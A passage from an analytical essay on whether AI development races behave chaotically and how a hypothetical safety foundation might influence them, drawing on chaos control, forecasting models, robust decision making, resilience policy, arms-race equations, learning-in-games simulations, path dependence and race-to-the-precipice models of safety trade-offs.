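Critics replied that pinball players need to control the ball, which is different from predicting it. One said that professionals can play for days without losing a ball. They catch it on a flipper, bring it to rest and shoot it up a ramp that returns it to the flippers, which wipes out the accumulated error each time. The critics added that speed can make up for poor prediction. Fusion reactors hold extremely unstable plasma in place with control systems that are fairly unsophisticated but react very fast.

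AI Impacts had described the same technique and took it to support its own case, because good players score by avoiding the chaotic part of the table. They do play that way, but the limit of 12 bounces applies only to a ball that nobody touches, and the players' consistent success undermines the claim that nobody can perform consistently well in a system they can't predict.

Whether the foundation can steer a race with feedback depends largely on whether it gets repeated chances to act, as a pinball player does with flippers. The slope of a pinball table brings every ball back to where the player can hit it, and no one else is playing the same ball. A race may pass a decision point only once, and rivals can also influence its course.

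### When short forecasts are enough

In *Prediction* (2021), the economists Millner and Heyen use a model to compare the value of short-range and long-range forecasts for a decision maker who can adjust. In each period, the decision maker receives new forecasts for every future period and chooses a number X, such as spending on flood defenses. The best choice, θ, changes over time. Missing it costs ½(X − θ)², and changing X costs ½α times the square of the change, where α measures how expensive adjustment is. One large change therefore costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount, which should make early warnings valuable.

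In Millner and Heyen's 2018 draft, the best policy is a weighted average of the present X and the expected values of θ, the best choice for each period. Suppose each period counts for 5% less than the one before, and α is 3, which is so high that the decision maker follows only about a tenth of the variation in θ. Their formula then gives the present X a weight of 58%, the current period's θ 19%, the next period's 11% and the one after that 6%. All periods five or more steps ahead together get about 2%.

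Millner and Heyen then considered how to divide a fixed amount of accuracy among forecasts for different distances. When their model accounts for newer forecasts replacing older ones, most of the accuracy goes to forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little to those more than ten ahead, even if adjustment is very costly. This is because a poor forecast of year ten does little damage if a much better one arrives in year eight. If one ignores this replacement, it can be best to favor forecasts of the far future, where uncertainty is greatest.

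The result depends on being able to adjust. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the research, gives the contrasting case of farmers, who can't switch crops halfway through the season and so need a forecast for all of it. In the model, every mistake can also be undone at a cost, and a miss of a given size causes the same loss whatever the state of the world, but neither is true of a race that could end in catastrophe.

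Millner and Heyen also assume that the decision maker doesn't influence θ. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change better than it suits the world's governments deciding how much to emit. By the same reasoning, it suits a hospital deciding how to use AI better than it suits a foundation whose new laboratory might alarm rivals.

### Plans that work tolerably in many futures

Later corrections help only if the first plan leaves room for them. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed a method for finding such plans, called robust decision making. Analysts start with a candidate plan and use a computer model to see how it would perform in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, without first deciding how likely each one is. They look for what the failures have in common and revise the plan, often by adding a warning sign to watch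 for and a response to it. Then they test it again. They want a plan that gives tolerable results across a wide range of futures, even if another plan would do better in the most likely one.

Suppose the foundation scores the outcome of a race from 0 to 100 and considers anything below 40 intolerable. These invented scores compare three plans.

| Plan | Rivals are careful | Rivals are reckless | Government takes control |
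|---|---|---|---|
| No laboratory | 60 | 30 | 45 |
| Large laboratory | 90 | 20 | 50 |
| Small laboratory that closes if rivals speed up | 70 | 42 | 47 |

If the three futures were equally likely, the large laboratory would have the highest expected score, 53.3 against 53 for the small one, but only the small one is tolerable in all three.

In "Tough Enough?", the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and David Thorstad ask whether the method implicitly relies on the probabilities it is meant to avoid, and why anyone should settle for a tolerable result instead of seeking the best. The first worry seems serious, because the foundation could make any plan look fragile by adding enough strange futures to the table, so it has to judge which ones to include. Defenders of the second view can add that each score is an estimate. If the 42 could be anything from 25 to 60, the foundation doesn't know that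 the small laboratory is tolerable.

The method works better when people disagree about which future is coming but agree about what a plan would do in each. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, describes AI overtaking humans within a few years, while others expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity did. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) recommends measures that could suit both futures, including independent audits and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own.

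### Resilience as a policy aim

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, place similar hopes in institutions. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that transformation will depend mainly on how fast people and organizations can change. They reject both the belief that superintelligence will remove every obstacle and the wish to protect existing institutions from disruption. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would therefore ask how to make trials faster and more efficient.

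They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so making models safe or keeping them out of the wrong hands will not be enough. They call resilience the most neglected defense and want it to become central. RAND (2026) recommends the same and defines resilience as the ability to withstand shocks, adapt and recover.

Resilience reduces the need for forecasts because the same preparation can help against many different shocks. A hospital that keeps offline copies of its records can go on treating patients after a cyberattack, whoever launched it. Resilience also makes feedback more useful by letting people correct larger errors, which gives them more time to notice that something has gone wrong.

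The journalist Derek Thompson is less hopeful, arguing that AI may acquire dangerous abilities that even its developers don't expect, and that governments may therefore have to keep some products off the market. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, an essay from the newsletter that published *The missing quadrant*, replies that such restrictions would be more burdensome and less effective than resilience. But it concedes that attackers don't have to wait for organizations to adopt AI, and that resilience requires ordinary policymaking to work better than it now does in the United States. So although the slow pace of institutions has benefits, it also delays defenders more than attackers.

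Defenders appear to be behind already. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. The goal of AI resilience is also vague. The more than 50 experts who gave their views for ITPro's *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* could not agree on a definition. Governments will struggle to correct course towards resilience if nobody can measure it.

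Resilience is also not guaranteed to help. Better defenses might make a faster race seem acceptable, just as research on geoengineering might weaken efforts to cut emissions. This seems a minor worry when the defenses protect hospital records, but a more serious one when a government believes it could survive almost anything its rivals build.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a problem for anyone who hopes to correct mistakes as they appear. When a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. Few people in 1900 could have foreseen what cars would do to cities, and rebuilding those cities around something else would now take decades. In control terms, the error may grow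 too large for any available correction before anyone can measure it.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a version of the fourth view for legislation. He wants to begin with laws that require AI companies to be open about their work, so that lawmakers can use the evidence to write stricter rules later. Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up* grants that laws are hard to undo, but points out that Amodei expects "powerful AI" within one or two years. Governments may not manage both steps in that time.

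Late changes are sometimes quick, however. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* describes how the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to cut off foreign nationals' access to its two most capable models. Within hours, the company had switched the models off for every customer. A government can evidently stop one company's service very fast. But the order affected far more people than it named, and no such order could take away what rivals had already learned.

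Collingridge's own advice was to prefer choices that remain easy to correct. Suppose the laboratory is worth either +100 or −100. If the foundation can never close it, opening it has a positive expected value only if the chance of a good result is above 50%. If the foundation could recognize a bad result early and close the laboratory after losing only 25, a chance above 20% would be enough. So if the foundation knows only that the chance is between 30% and 70%, it could justify opening the laboratory only if it could close it early.

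The foundation can close the laboratory and stop paying salaries, but the engineers would keep their training and rivals would keep any discovery they had copied. If these lasting effects raised the loss to 80, the required chance would rise to about 44%. That lies between 30% and 70%, so knowing that the chance is in this range would no longer be enough to decide.

### No second try

A farmer who plants the wrong crop can plant again next year. Recovery is also possible in the chaotic systems that Ott and colleagues studied. A large random disturbance can knock such a system off its orbit, but the system eventually returns and the controller can regain control. If the transition to superhuman AI ends in extinction, however, nobody gets another attempt.

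Trial and error is also dangerous when some errors can't be undone. If each trial carries a 1% risk of such an error, the chance of getting through 50 trials without one is only about 60%.

Defenders of feedback can reply that a transition happens in many smaller steps. Early AI systems may be too weak to cause an irreversible disaster but capable enough to reveal faults that people can fix before building stronger ones. Resilience would also make fewer errors irreversible. This reply is convincing if capabilities grow gradually and strong systems fail in much the same ways as weak ones, and less convincing otherwise. The controller of a chaotic system relies on measurements made close to the chosen orbit, and the Caltech notes advise using them only there. Lessons from weak AI systems could likewise apply only to systems of similar strength.

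### No signal from the far future

Even an actor who gets many attempts has to learn from them, and the distant future provides no feedback. *Unintended Consequences* (Halpern, Piermont and Vierø, 2026) compares cases in which feedback corrects a false belief with cases in which it doesn't. In one case, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. He expects the bounty to improve matters from −2 to −1 on a scale that counts both snakes and payments. Instead, people breed cobras for the money, many escape, and the result is −5. The governor sees that there are more snakes than before and cancels the bounty.

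In another case, an imaginary tribe performs a ritual before dawn every day because its members believe the sun would not rise otherwise. The sun always rises, so they could discover their mistake only by skipping the ritual, which they think would be disastrous. A foundation that credits its laboratory with preventing a catastrophe could be in the same position.

A third case shows that feedback may not even lead to settled behavior. Someone believes that one of two options succeeds 75% of the time and the other 50%, but doesn't know which is which. In fact, both succeed 50% of the time. After enough attempts with the first option, they conclude that the second is better and switch, and later they switch back for the same reason. They keep switching forever because the truth is not among the possibilities they consider.

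*When decay meets stakes*, an entry in an essay competition on longtermism, offers a partial answer. It proposes making public forecasts about near-term indicators, scoring them, and linking the successful ones into longer causal chains. Long-run commitments would stay reversible until they had passed these tests. The foundation might forecast whether rivals will adopt its safety methods within a year, and then whether companies that adopt them have fewer accidents. Such tests could expose a mistake like the governor's, but they can't check the last link, which is whether fewer accidents this decade will lead to a better world in a thousand years.

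Defenders of the fourth view could instead aim for something that people can observe throughout, such as keeping governments and companies able to change course. They could steer towards this without feedback from the year 3000. But they would have to assume that a world where governments and companies can still change course will probably turn out better than one where they can't. Defenders of the third view make this kind of judgment about lasting states, while defenders of the second view think we cannot justify it.

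## Are technological races chaotic?

The first view is strongest if a race mixes small differences as thoroughly as the logistic map does, and the fourth works only if errors grow slowly enough for someone to correct them. It is hard to determine empirically whether real races behave in these ways.

Two copies of a chaotic race that differed in some trivial way would drift apart exponentially. Nobody can run a second copy, but researchers can test for chaos by searching the historical record for two moments when the race was in nearly the same state and measuring how fast the two histories separated afterwards.

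Such moments are hard to find. Suppose two states match if every variable falls in the same tenth of its range. With three variables, about one pair of moments in a thousand will match, and with ten variables, about one in ten billion. Twenty years of quarterly figures contain 80 moments, or 3,160 pairs, which gives about three matches with three variables and almost certainly none with ten. Even if two moments match, the rules of the race may have changed between them.

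Random shocks, like chaos, make similar histories diverge. If a system has only a few variables, a long record can separate chaos from noise, because forecasts of a chaotic system are accurate at first and then lose accuracy at a steady rate. In *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, Galla and Farmer (2011) warn that chaos with many variables can be effectively indistinguishable from noise.

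### From neurons to markets

The clearest evidence of chaos in living things comes from small systems that experimenters can control. In one experiment described in the AI Impacts survey, researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and people. Below nine flashes a second, the retina responded in the same way to every flash. Above nine, the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. The logistic map goes through the same kind of doubling as its constant rises, which makes chaos a convincing explanation.

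Recordings of the whole brain are harder to interpret. During an epileptic seizure they are clearly chaotic, and errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. For normal brain activity, some researchers find signs of chaos, while others show that certain kinds of noise produce similar signs. If continuous recordings can't show whether normal brain activity is chaotic, yearly figures for research spending are unlikely to show whether a technological race is.

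AI Impacts says it has little expertise on societies and mainly wants to establish that some chaos exists in them. Its best example is traffic, where the flow of cars can vary chaotically. Financial markets also provide some evidence, but AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) points out that investors look for patterns and respond to them, so a pattern may disappear once someone has found it. *Chaos theory and social science* (1995) quotes the economists William Baumol and Jess Benhabib, who called the evidence of chaos in economics "only suggestive".

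Chaos in people's brains would not by itself make a race chaotic. A layer of orderly behavior can shield large events from small disturbances. In a computer, for example, every bit is held at 0 or 1, so tiny electrical fluctuations don't build up. Organizations have similar layers. If a company's board votes 8 to 1 to delay a product, one director's bad night of sleep makes no difference, though it might if the vote were 5 to 4. Evidence about neurons therefore doesn't settle whether races are chaotic, and most of what we know about races comes from models.

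### Equations for an arms race

Lewis Fry Richardson, a pioneer of mathematical weather forecasting, also wrote down the best-known model of an arms race. Let x and y be two countries' levels of armament. Then

dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

Each country arms faster in response to its rival's weapons, at rates k and l. The cost of its own weapons slows it down, at rates α and β, and g and h represent standing grievances. The race settles at a steady level if αβ is greater than kl and escalates without limit if αβ is smaller.

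These equations cannot produce chaos because nothing in them folds diverging paths back into a limited region. If two versions of the race start slightly apart, the gap between them follows the same equations without the grievance terms, which cancel, so it either dies away or can grow forever.

If α and β are 1 and k and l are 0.5, a push that adds one unit to the first country's grievance raises its final armament by 1.33 and its rival's by 0.67. If k and l are 0.9, the same push raises them by 5.3 and 4.7. A race close to the point of escalation therefore magnifies the effects of small pushes but never changes their direction.

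Richardson tested a simplified version on the years before the First World War. He added up the military spending of France, Russia, Germany and Austria-Hungary, and his equations implied that the total would diverge exponentially from a fixed level. In the best fit, that level is about £194 million.

| Year | Total spending (£ million) | Excess over £194 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 199 | 5 |
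| 1910 | 205 | 11 |
| 1911 | 215 | 21 |
| 1912 | 239 | 45 |
| 1913 | 289 | 95 |

The excess roughly doubled every year. According to the equation, if the four countries had spent just over £5 million less in 1909, their spending would have fallen instead of rising. This is extreme sensitivity to a small change, but anyone who believed the equation would have known which direction of change would make spending fall. Five totals are weak evidence for the equation, however, and many other curves would fit them about as well.

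In *Chaos – a Model for the Outbreak of War* (1984), the physicist Alvin Saperstein replaced the straight-line reactions with curved ones. Here x and y are the shares of available resources that two countries spend on arms in year n:

xₙ₊₁ = 4a yₙ(1 − yₙ)

yₙ₊₁ = 4b xₙ(1 − xₙ)

The constants a and b lie between 0 and 1 and measure how strongly each country reacts. The model is chaotic if small gaps grow on average, which means that the long-run average of

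½ ln|16ab(1 − 2x)(1 − 2y)|

is positive. If a and b are equal, the model amounts to two interwoven copies of the logistic map with its constant set to 4a. Spending then settles at a steady level if a is between 0.25 and 0.75. Chaos begins when a reaches about 0.89, though narrow bands of regular cycles remain above that point. At 0.95, the Lyapunov exponent is about 0.43 a year, so errors double roughly every 19 months. A mistake of one percentage point in estimating a country's spending would grow to 30 points in about eight years.

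The curve that creates the chaos is hard to believe at its upper end, where a country whose rival spent everything on arms would spend nothing the following year. The chaos also depends on the delay between one year's budget and the next, because two quantities that respond to each other continuously under fixed rules can't be chaotic, however curved their reactions are. A race between two laboratories that watch each other daily would need at least one more variable, such as the supply of chips, to be chaotic.

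*Complex dynamics and control of arms race* (Feichtinger, Behrens and Prskawetz, 1997) found complicated behavior in a later model only if neither country had an absolute advantage in its armaments and its ability to keep paying for them. A race with a clear leader should therefore be easier to predict than a close one.

Siegfried Grossmann and Gottfried Mayer-Kress, who studied a related model in 1989, objected to treating chaos as a sign of war. Chaotic spending stays within bounds, and they thought the real danger was instability, in which spending grows without limit. *Chaos theory and social science* notes that both they and Saperstein left open how closely their models match real arms races.

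### Learning to play against a rival

In the arms-race models, whether chaos appears depends on reaction curves that the modeler chooses. Galla and Farmer instead generated games at random and let the players learn. Each of two players had 50 possible moves. For every combination of moves, the computer drew both payoffs from a bell curve and kept them fixed for the whole run. A parameter Γ set the correlation between the two payoffs. At −1, one player's gain equaled the other's loss, and at 0 their payoffs were unrelated.

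The players kept a score Q for each move. After each round, a fraction α of the old score faded, and the player added what the move would have earned on average against the rival's current mix of moves:

new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + latest payoff

The players then chose each move with probability proportional to e^(βQ), so a high β meant they strongly favored whatever had worked. Economists have found that this kind of rule describes fairly well how people learn simple games. The simulation had no randomness once the payoffs were fixed, so any irregular play had to come from the learning itself.

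The players usually settled on fixed strategies if they forgot quickly and their interests were directly opposed. If they had long memories and their payoffs were less strongly opposed, they often never stopped changing their strategies, either in cycles or chaotically. In one chaotic run, a move could be very likely for a short time and have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷² at other times. Estimates from experiments with people suggest that real players may be in or near the chaotic range, but those experiments used games with only a few moves.

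Adding players makes settling down harder. Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, simulated games with two to five players, starting from 500 random points for each setting. They counted play as chaotic if it had neither settled nor begun to repeat after 500,000 steps. They also worked out mathematically what happens when players have a very large number of moves. If the payoffs of p players are unrelated, play settles at a single point only if

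α/β > √(e(p − 1))

where e is about 2.718. With β at 0.05, two players have to forget at least 8% of their past scores each round, five players 16%, and ten players 25%. With directly opposed interests, two players avoid chaos as long as they forget at all, but three or more can be chaotic even if they forget a little. This has an awkward implication for the foundation, because a new laboratory is a new player. Opening it could make the race harder to predict for everyone, including the foundation.

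The degree of competition matters as much as the number of players. When players' payoffs tended to rise and fall together, Sanders and colleagues found no lasting chaos. Players with long memories instead settled into one of many stable patterns, depending on where they started. A race might therefore be path dependent if every laboratory fears the same accident, but chaotic if they compete for a single prize.

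Chaos could still be specific to one learning rule. *Best reply structure and equilibrium convergence in generic games* (Pangallo, Heinrich and Farmer, 2019) compared six rules, including one in which players try to anticipate their rival, and looked for cycles in the players' best replies. For example, one company may want to sell in whichever market its rival is in, while the rival wants to avoid it. The first keeps following and the second keeps leaving, so their best replies cycle forever. The more such cycles dominated a game, the more often the rules failed to settle. About 85% of games had no cycles when each player had two moves and the payoffs were unrelated, but only 2.7% had none when each player had ten moves and the payoffs were strongly opposed (Γ = −0.7).

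A race that never settles can still follow a regular cycle, so it isn't necessarily chaotic. In *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning*, Frey and Goldstone (2013) had groups of people play a game similar to rock-paper-scissors. The game rewarded players for thinking exactly one step ahead of the others. The groups moved in steady cycles, with players thinking roughly two steps ahead, although economists had argued that such reasoning would bring players to an equilibrium.

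Real races are also not random games. Pangallo and colleagues draw a comparison with ecology, where the biologist Robert May showed that randomly assembled ecosystems become less stable as they grow. Many large ecosystems have nevertheless lasted a very long time, evidently because they are not random. Contracts, regulators and habits could steady a race in the same way. Given the simulations, it is reasonable to expect chaos in a contest with many rivals and many options, but they don't show that any particular race is chaotic.

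Even when a system is proven to be chaotic, the direction of an intervention's long-run effect can be clear. *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games* (Bielawski, Chotibut and colleagues, 2025) models a very large population choosing repeatedly between two options that get worse as more people choose them, like two roads into a city. It proves that if the roads are not equally fast and people adapt quickly enough, the numbers on each road become chaotic. Yet the long-run average always equals the equilibrium. If a toll moved the equilibrium share of drivers on one road from 60% to 55%, the average share would also fall to 55%, though traffic on a particular day would remain unpredictable. Average travel times are longer under chaos than if the drivers had settled down.

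### When an early lead grows

The economist W. Brian Arthur proposed a model in which small events matter for a different reason. In *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), two technologies compete for users, and each improves as more people adopt it. *Path dependence* gives the example of railways, which benefit from using the same track gauge as the lines they connect to. AI developers may likewise prefer the software tools that most other developers already use.

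Suppose half of all users prefer technology A by 5 units of value and half prefer B by 5. Each new adopter of a technology makes it worth 1 unit more to everyone, and users arrive one at a time in random order. At first, everyone chooses their favorite, so A's lead over B randomly rises or falls by one with each arrival. But if A ever gets six adopters ahead, every later user will choose A, even those who prefer B, and the market is locked in.

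Before anyone adopts either technology, each has a 50% chance of winning, and the contest lasts 36 adoptions on average. Giving A one adopter at the start raises its chance to 58%, and giving it three raises it to 75%. After lock-in, changing the outcome takes a much larger intervention. Once A is 100 adopters ahead, a subsidy for B has to exceed 95 units to attract even the people who originally preferred B. Arthur had described the same pattern in a 1983 working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, and warned that the market may settle on the worse technology even if every user chooses sensibly.

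The Pólya urn, where each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color, is a simpler version of this process. If the urn starts with one red ball and one black, the chance of two reds in the first two draws is ½ × ⅔, or ⅓. The chance of two blacks is also ⅓, which leaves ⅓ for one of each. However many balls are drawn, every possible number of reds is equally likely, so the long-run share of red is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

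| Starting balls | Expected final share of red | Chance that red ends with a majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 red, 1 black | 0.500 | 50% |
| 2 red, 1 black | 0.667 | 75% |
| 50 red, 50 black | 0.500 | 50% |
| 51 red, 50 black | 0.505 | 54% |

An extra red ball always helps red, whenever it is added and whatever the later draws are, but how much it helps varies. At the start it adds 17 percentage points to red's expected share, and after 98 evenly split draws it adds half a point. In the logistic map, by contrast, knowing about a nudge soon stops helping us predict whether x will be higher or lower.

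This is harder in practice than in the urn model, where nobody reacts to the extra ball. A rival who sees the foundation promoting one safety standard might start promoting another. Knowing how to spread a standard is also not much use unless the foundation can tell whether it would make AI safer.

### Forty-eight songs in nine separate markets

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, ran the same history several times, which historians cannot do. They built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. The site randomly assigned each visitor to one of nine groups. In one group, people saw only the names of the songs and bands. In the other eight, they also saw how often earlier visitors in their own group had downloaded each song, with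 all counts starting at zero.

Songs that did well with independent listeners tended to do well in the eight groups, but the relationship was weak. A song in the independent listeners' top five had about a 50% chance of finishing in a group's top five. "Lockdown" ranked 26th among independent listeners, first in one group and 40th in another. When the researchers made popularity more prominent by listing the songs in order of downloads, the results became more unequal and less predictable.

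This looks much more like the urn than like chaos. Each group contained different people, so the histories diverged through chance and imitation. The experiment didn't test whether tiny differences grew exponentially. Quality also limited how much the outcomes varied, since the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well.

In a later experiment with this kind of market, *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the download counts partway through, so that the least popular songs appeared to be the most popular. For most songs, the false popularity became real, but the very best songs eventually recovered. The intervention therefore worked in the expected direction, but less well against a large difference in quality. A company that has spent billions on one kind of AI system, though, has stronger reasons than someone downloading a song to check whether the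 crowd is right.

### Inventions made more than once

The music market suggests that accidents can decide who wins, but the history of invention suggests that they have less influence on what people invent. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone at the US patent office on 14 February 1876, so the world would still have had telephones if Bell had never been born. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. The sociologist Robert Merton later examined 264 such cases, of which 179 involved two discoverers and 51 involved three.

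But a list of repeated discoveries leaves out those that only one person made. The historian Derek de Solla Price compared Merton's figures with a game of chance in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963). Suppose 1,000 discoveries are ready to be made, and scientists make 1,000 attempts, each hitting one discovery at random. On average, 184 discoveries will be hit twice and 61 three times, which is close to Merton's 179 and 51. But 368 will be hit only once, and another 368 will not be hit at all. Merton's figures, which seem to show that discoveries are inevitable, are therefore also consistent with a world in which individuals often determine when a discovery arrives.

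*The structure of invention* (2007) notes that some technologies come from one person working alone and others from several groups. Races by definition involve several groups, so reaching the goal depends less on any one participant. Suppose each of eight laboratories has a 10% chance per year, spread evenly over time, of reaching a breakthrough. The average wait for the first breakthrough is about 15 months, and closing one laboratory adds only two months. With two laboratories, the average wait is five years, and closing one adds another five years.

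These calculations treat the laboratories as independent. If all eight rely on the same chip supplier, a single law or accident could delay all of them. Repeated invention is also weak evidence about the terms on which a technology arrives. The telephone would have been invented without Bell, but who would own the patent and how the early networks would develop were not settled in advance.

### Different parts of one race

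A single race probably contains all of these processes. Chaos is most plausible in competition over releases, prices and hiring, especially if several well-matched rivals have many options, remember past rounds and gain at each other's expense. Delays in responding to a rival's moves also make chaos more likely. Total spending by two opposed blocs may behave more like Richardson's equations, in which a small push can have a large effect in a known direction.

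Increasing returns matter more for tools, technical standards and the places where engineers gather. They are strongest when each new user makes a technology more valuable to the next, and when switching is expensive. Accidents should have the least effect on whether a breakthrough happens at all when many teams are working from the same published knowledge.

How much the foundation can achieve therefore depends on what it tries to change. Trying to influence which company releases a product first next spring is probably hopeless once the companies have made more than a few moves. Closing one of eight similar laboratories would barely delay a breakthrough. Persuading the first few companies to adopt a common safety test could have a lasting effect, and the foundation would at least know that its support made adoption more likely, unless rivals opposed the test because the foundation funded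 it.

These processes can also combine. Chaotic competition between companies could determine which of them is ahead when customers begin to settle on one system, making the winner impossible to predict. Increasing returns could then make that company hard to replace after a few years and preserve its lead for decades.

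## Does the same intervention help in one case and harm in another?

An intervention can help in one case and harm in another even without chaos. In several simple models of a race, the same step, such as publishing what each laboratory can do, makes disaster less likely under some conditions and more likely under others. Nothing in these models depends on tiny details, so someone who knew a few broad facts, such as how badly the rivals want to beat each other, could work out in advance whether the step would help or harm.

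### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team is assigned a random capability, c, between 0 and a maximum, µ. It then chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

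Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, skill decides most races and a team gains little by cutting corners.

In a race where e is 1 and µ is 2, suppose team A has a capability of 1.6 and team B has 1.0. If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that capability. A chooses a safety level of 0.8 and B chooses 0.5, so their scores are also 0.8 and 0.5. A wins, with a 20% risk of disaster.

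Now suppose someone publishes both capabilities. B can see exactly how many precautions it would have to drop to overtake A. A can prevent this only by lowering its own safety to 0.6, the gap between the two capabilities. Its score is then 1.0, which B could match only by abandoning all precautions and making a disaster certain. Publication therefore doubles the risk from 20% to 40%. But if B's capability is 0.2, the gap is 1.4 and A can win with complete safety, so publication cuts the risk from 20% to zero.

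The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the average risk of disaster over all the capabilities that two teams might have.

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (µ) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

If the teams already know their own capabilities, telling them each other's reduces the risk in the first row, makes no difference in the third and increases the risk in the other two. The danger comes mainly from races in which even the winner is weak if capabilities are private, and from close finishes if they are public. As µ rises, weak winners become rare faster than close finishes do, so secrecy becomes safer than disclosure.

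Adding teams can also raise or lower the risk. With e at 0.5 and each team knowing only its own capability, going from two teams to five raises the risk from 56% to 72% if µ is 1, but lowers it from 3% to 1.3% if µ is 5. When µ is 5, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When teams know all the capabilities or none, Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams only increase the danger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a similar result by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, in which dividing an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed.

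These results count against the foundation's laboratory, but not decisively. In the model, every team sets its safety level by the same calculation. A laboratory that kept to strict rules whatever its rivals did would seldom win, and would put less pressure on them than an ordinary competitor would.

The results about information also depend on the assumption that the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) let luck affect who wins. A number they call decisiveness determines how much a lead improves a team's chance of winning. A team that is 0.5 ahead wins 62% of the time if decisiveness is 1, and more than 99% of the time if it is 10. They find that public information is safer than private information except in highly decisive races. Close rivals still reduce safety when they learn how close they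 are, but a small reduction no longer guarantees victory, and teams that learn they are far apart compete less.

### When a safety rule helps

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race as a series of steps, with a small benefit at each step and a large prize at the end. A developer can pay to follow safety procedures, or skip them and move faster but risk a setback that wipes out its gains. Over time, developers copy whichever strategy earns more.

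In a short race, the prize outweighs everything else, so the table leaves out the small benefits along the way. It shows what a developer can expect to win per round if skipping precautions makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. The unit is the prize divided by the number of steps.

| Developer's choice | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.5 | 0 |
| Unsafe, 20% risk of a setback | 1.2 | 0.6 |
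| Unsafe, 60% risk | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Unsafe, 90% risk | 0.15 | 0.075 |

At a risk of 60%, a developer earns more by being unsafe whatever its rival does. But two unsafe developers get 0.3 each, while two safe ones would get 0.5, so a rule that makes both safe leaves them better off. At 20%, two unsafe developers get 0.6 each, so the same rule leaves them worse off. At 90%, safe behavior spreads without a rule. The boundaries between these cases are 1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s), or about 33% and 78% in this example, where s is now the speed of an unsafe developer.

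The advice reverses when the race is long. Suppose the prize is 10,000 and each step brings in 4. Averaged over the race, the prize is worth 100 per step if there are 100 steps, but only 0.01 if there are a million. Developers in the long race therefore care about their steady income and tend to be careful. When the risk of a setback is fairly low, they can be more careful than is good for them as a group. In that case, Han and colleagues recommend encouraging developers to take risks, and stricter monitoring makes them worse off.

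That recommendation is based only on the developers' welfare, measured as their average payoff. Han and colleagues get broadly similar results when all the racers share the damage from a setback, but they don't count people outside the race. If a failure could kill bystanders, precautions would be justified at a much lower risk of failure. The case against regulation is therefore stronger for products that might flop than for products that might cause a catastrophe.

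People don't necessarily respond to risk as the model assumes either. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants play a version of this race. A safe move advanced a player one step, and an unsafe move one and a half. Depending on the group, a player who always played unsafe and won or tied faced a 10%, 60% or 90% risk of a setback. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but found no significant difference. A separate measure of each person's appetite for risk also didn't predict who played unsafe.

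In the fullest analysis, which covers 338 participants, the odds that a player chose the unsafe move were about 80% higher if the rival's last move was unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their main predictions had failed, so the findings need a new test. If that test confirms them, exposing one company's carelessness could encourage its rivals to copy it, and a campaign about the size of the danger might change little.

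### Pacing, verification and weak rules

Teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once, but real companies can respond to each other as they go. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up or pause at any time while safety research advances steadily. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race when that risk is low, but self-interest leads them to keep pace with safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either pattern can last.

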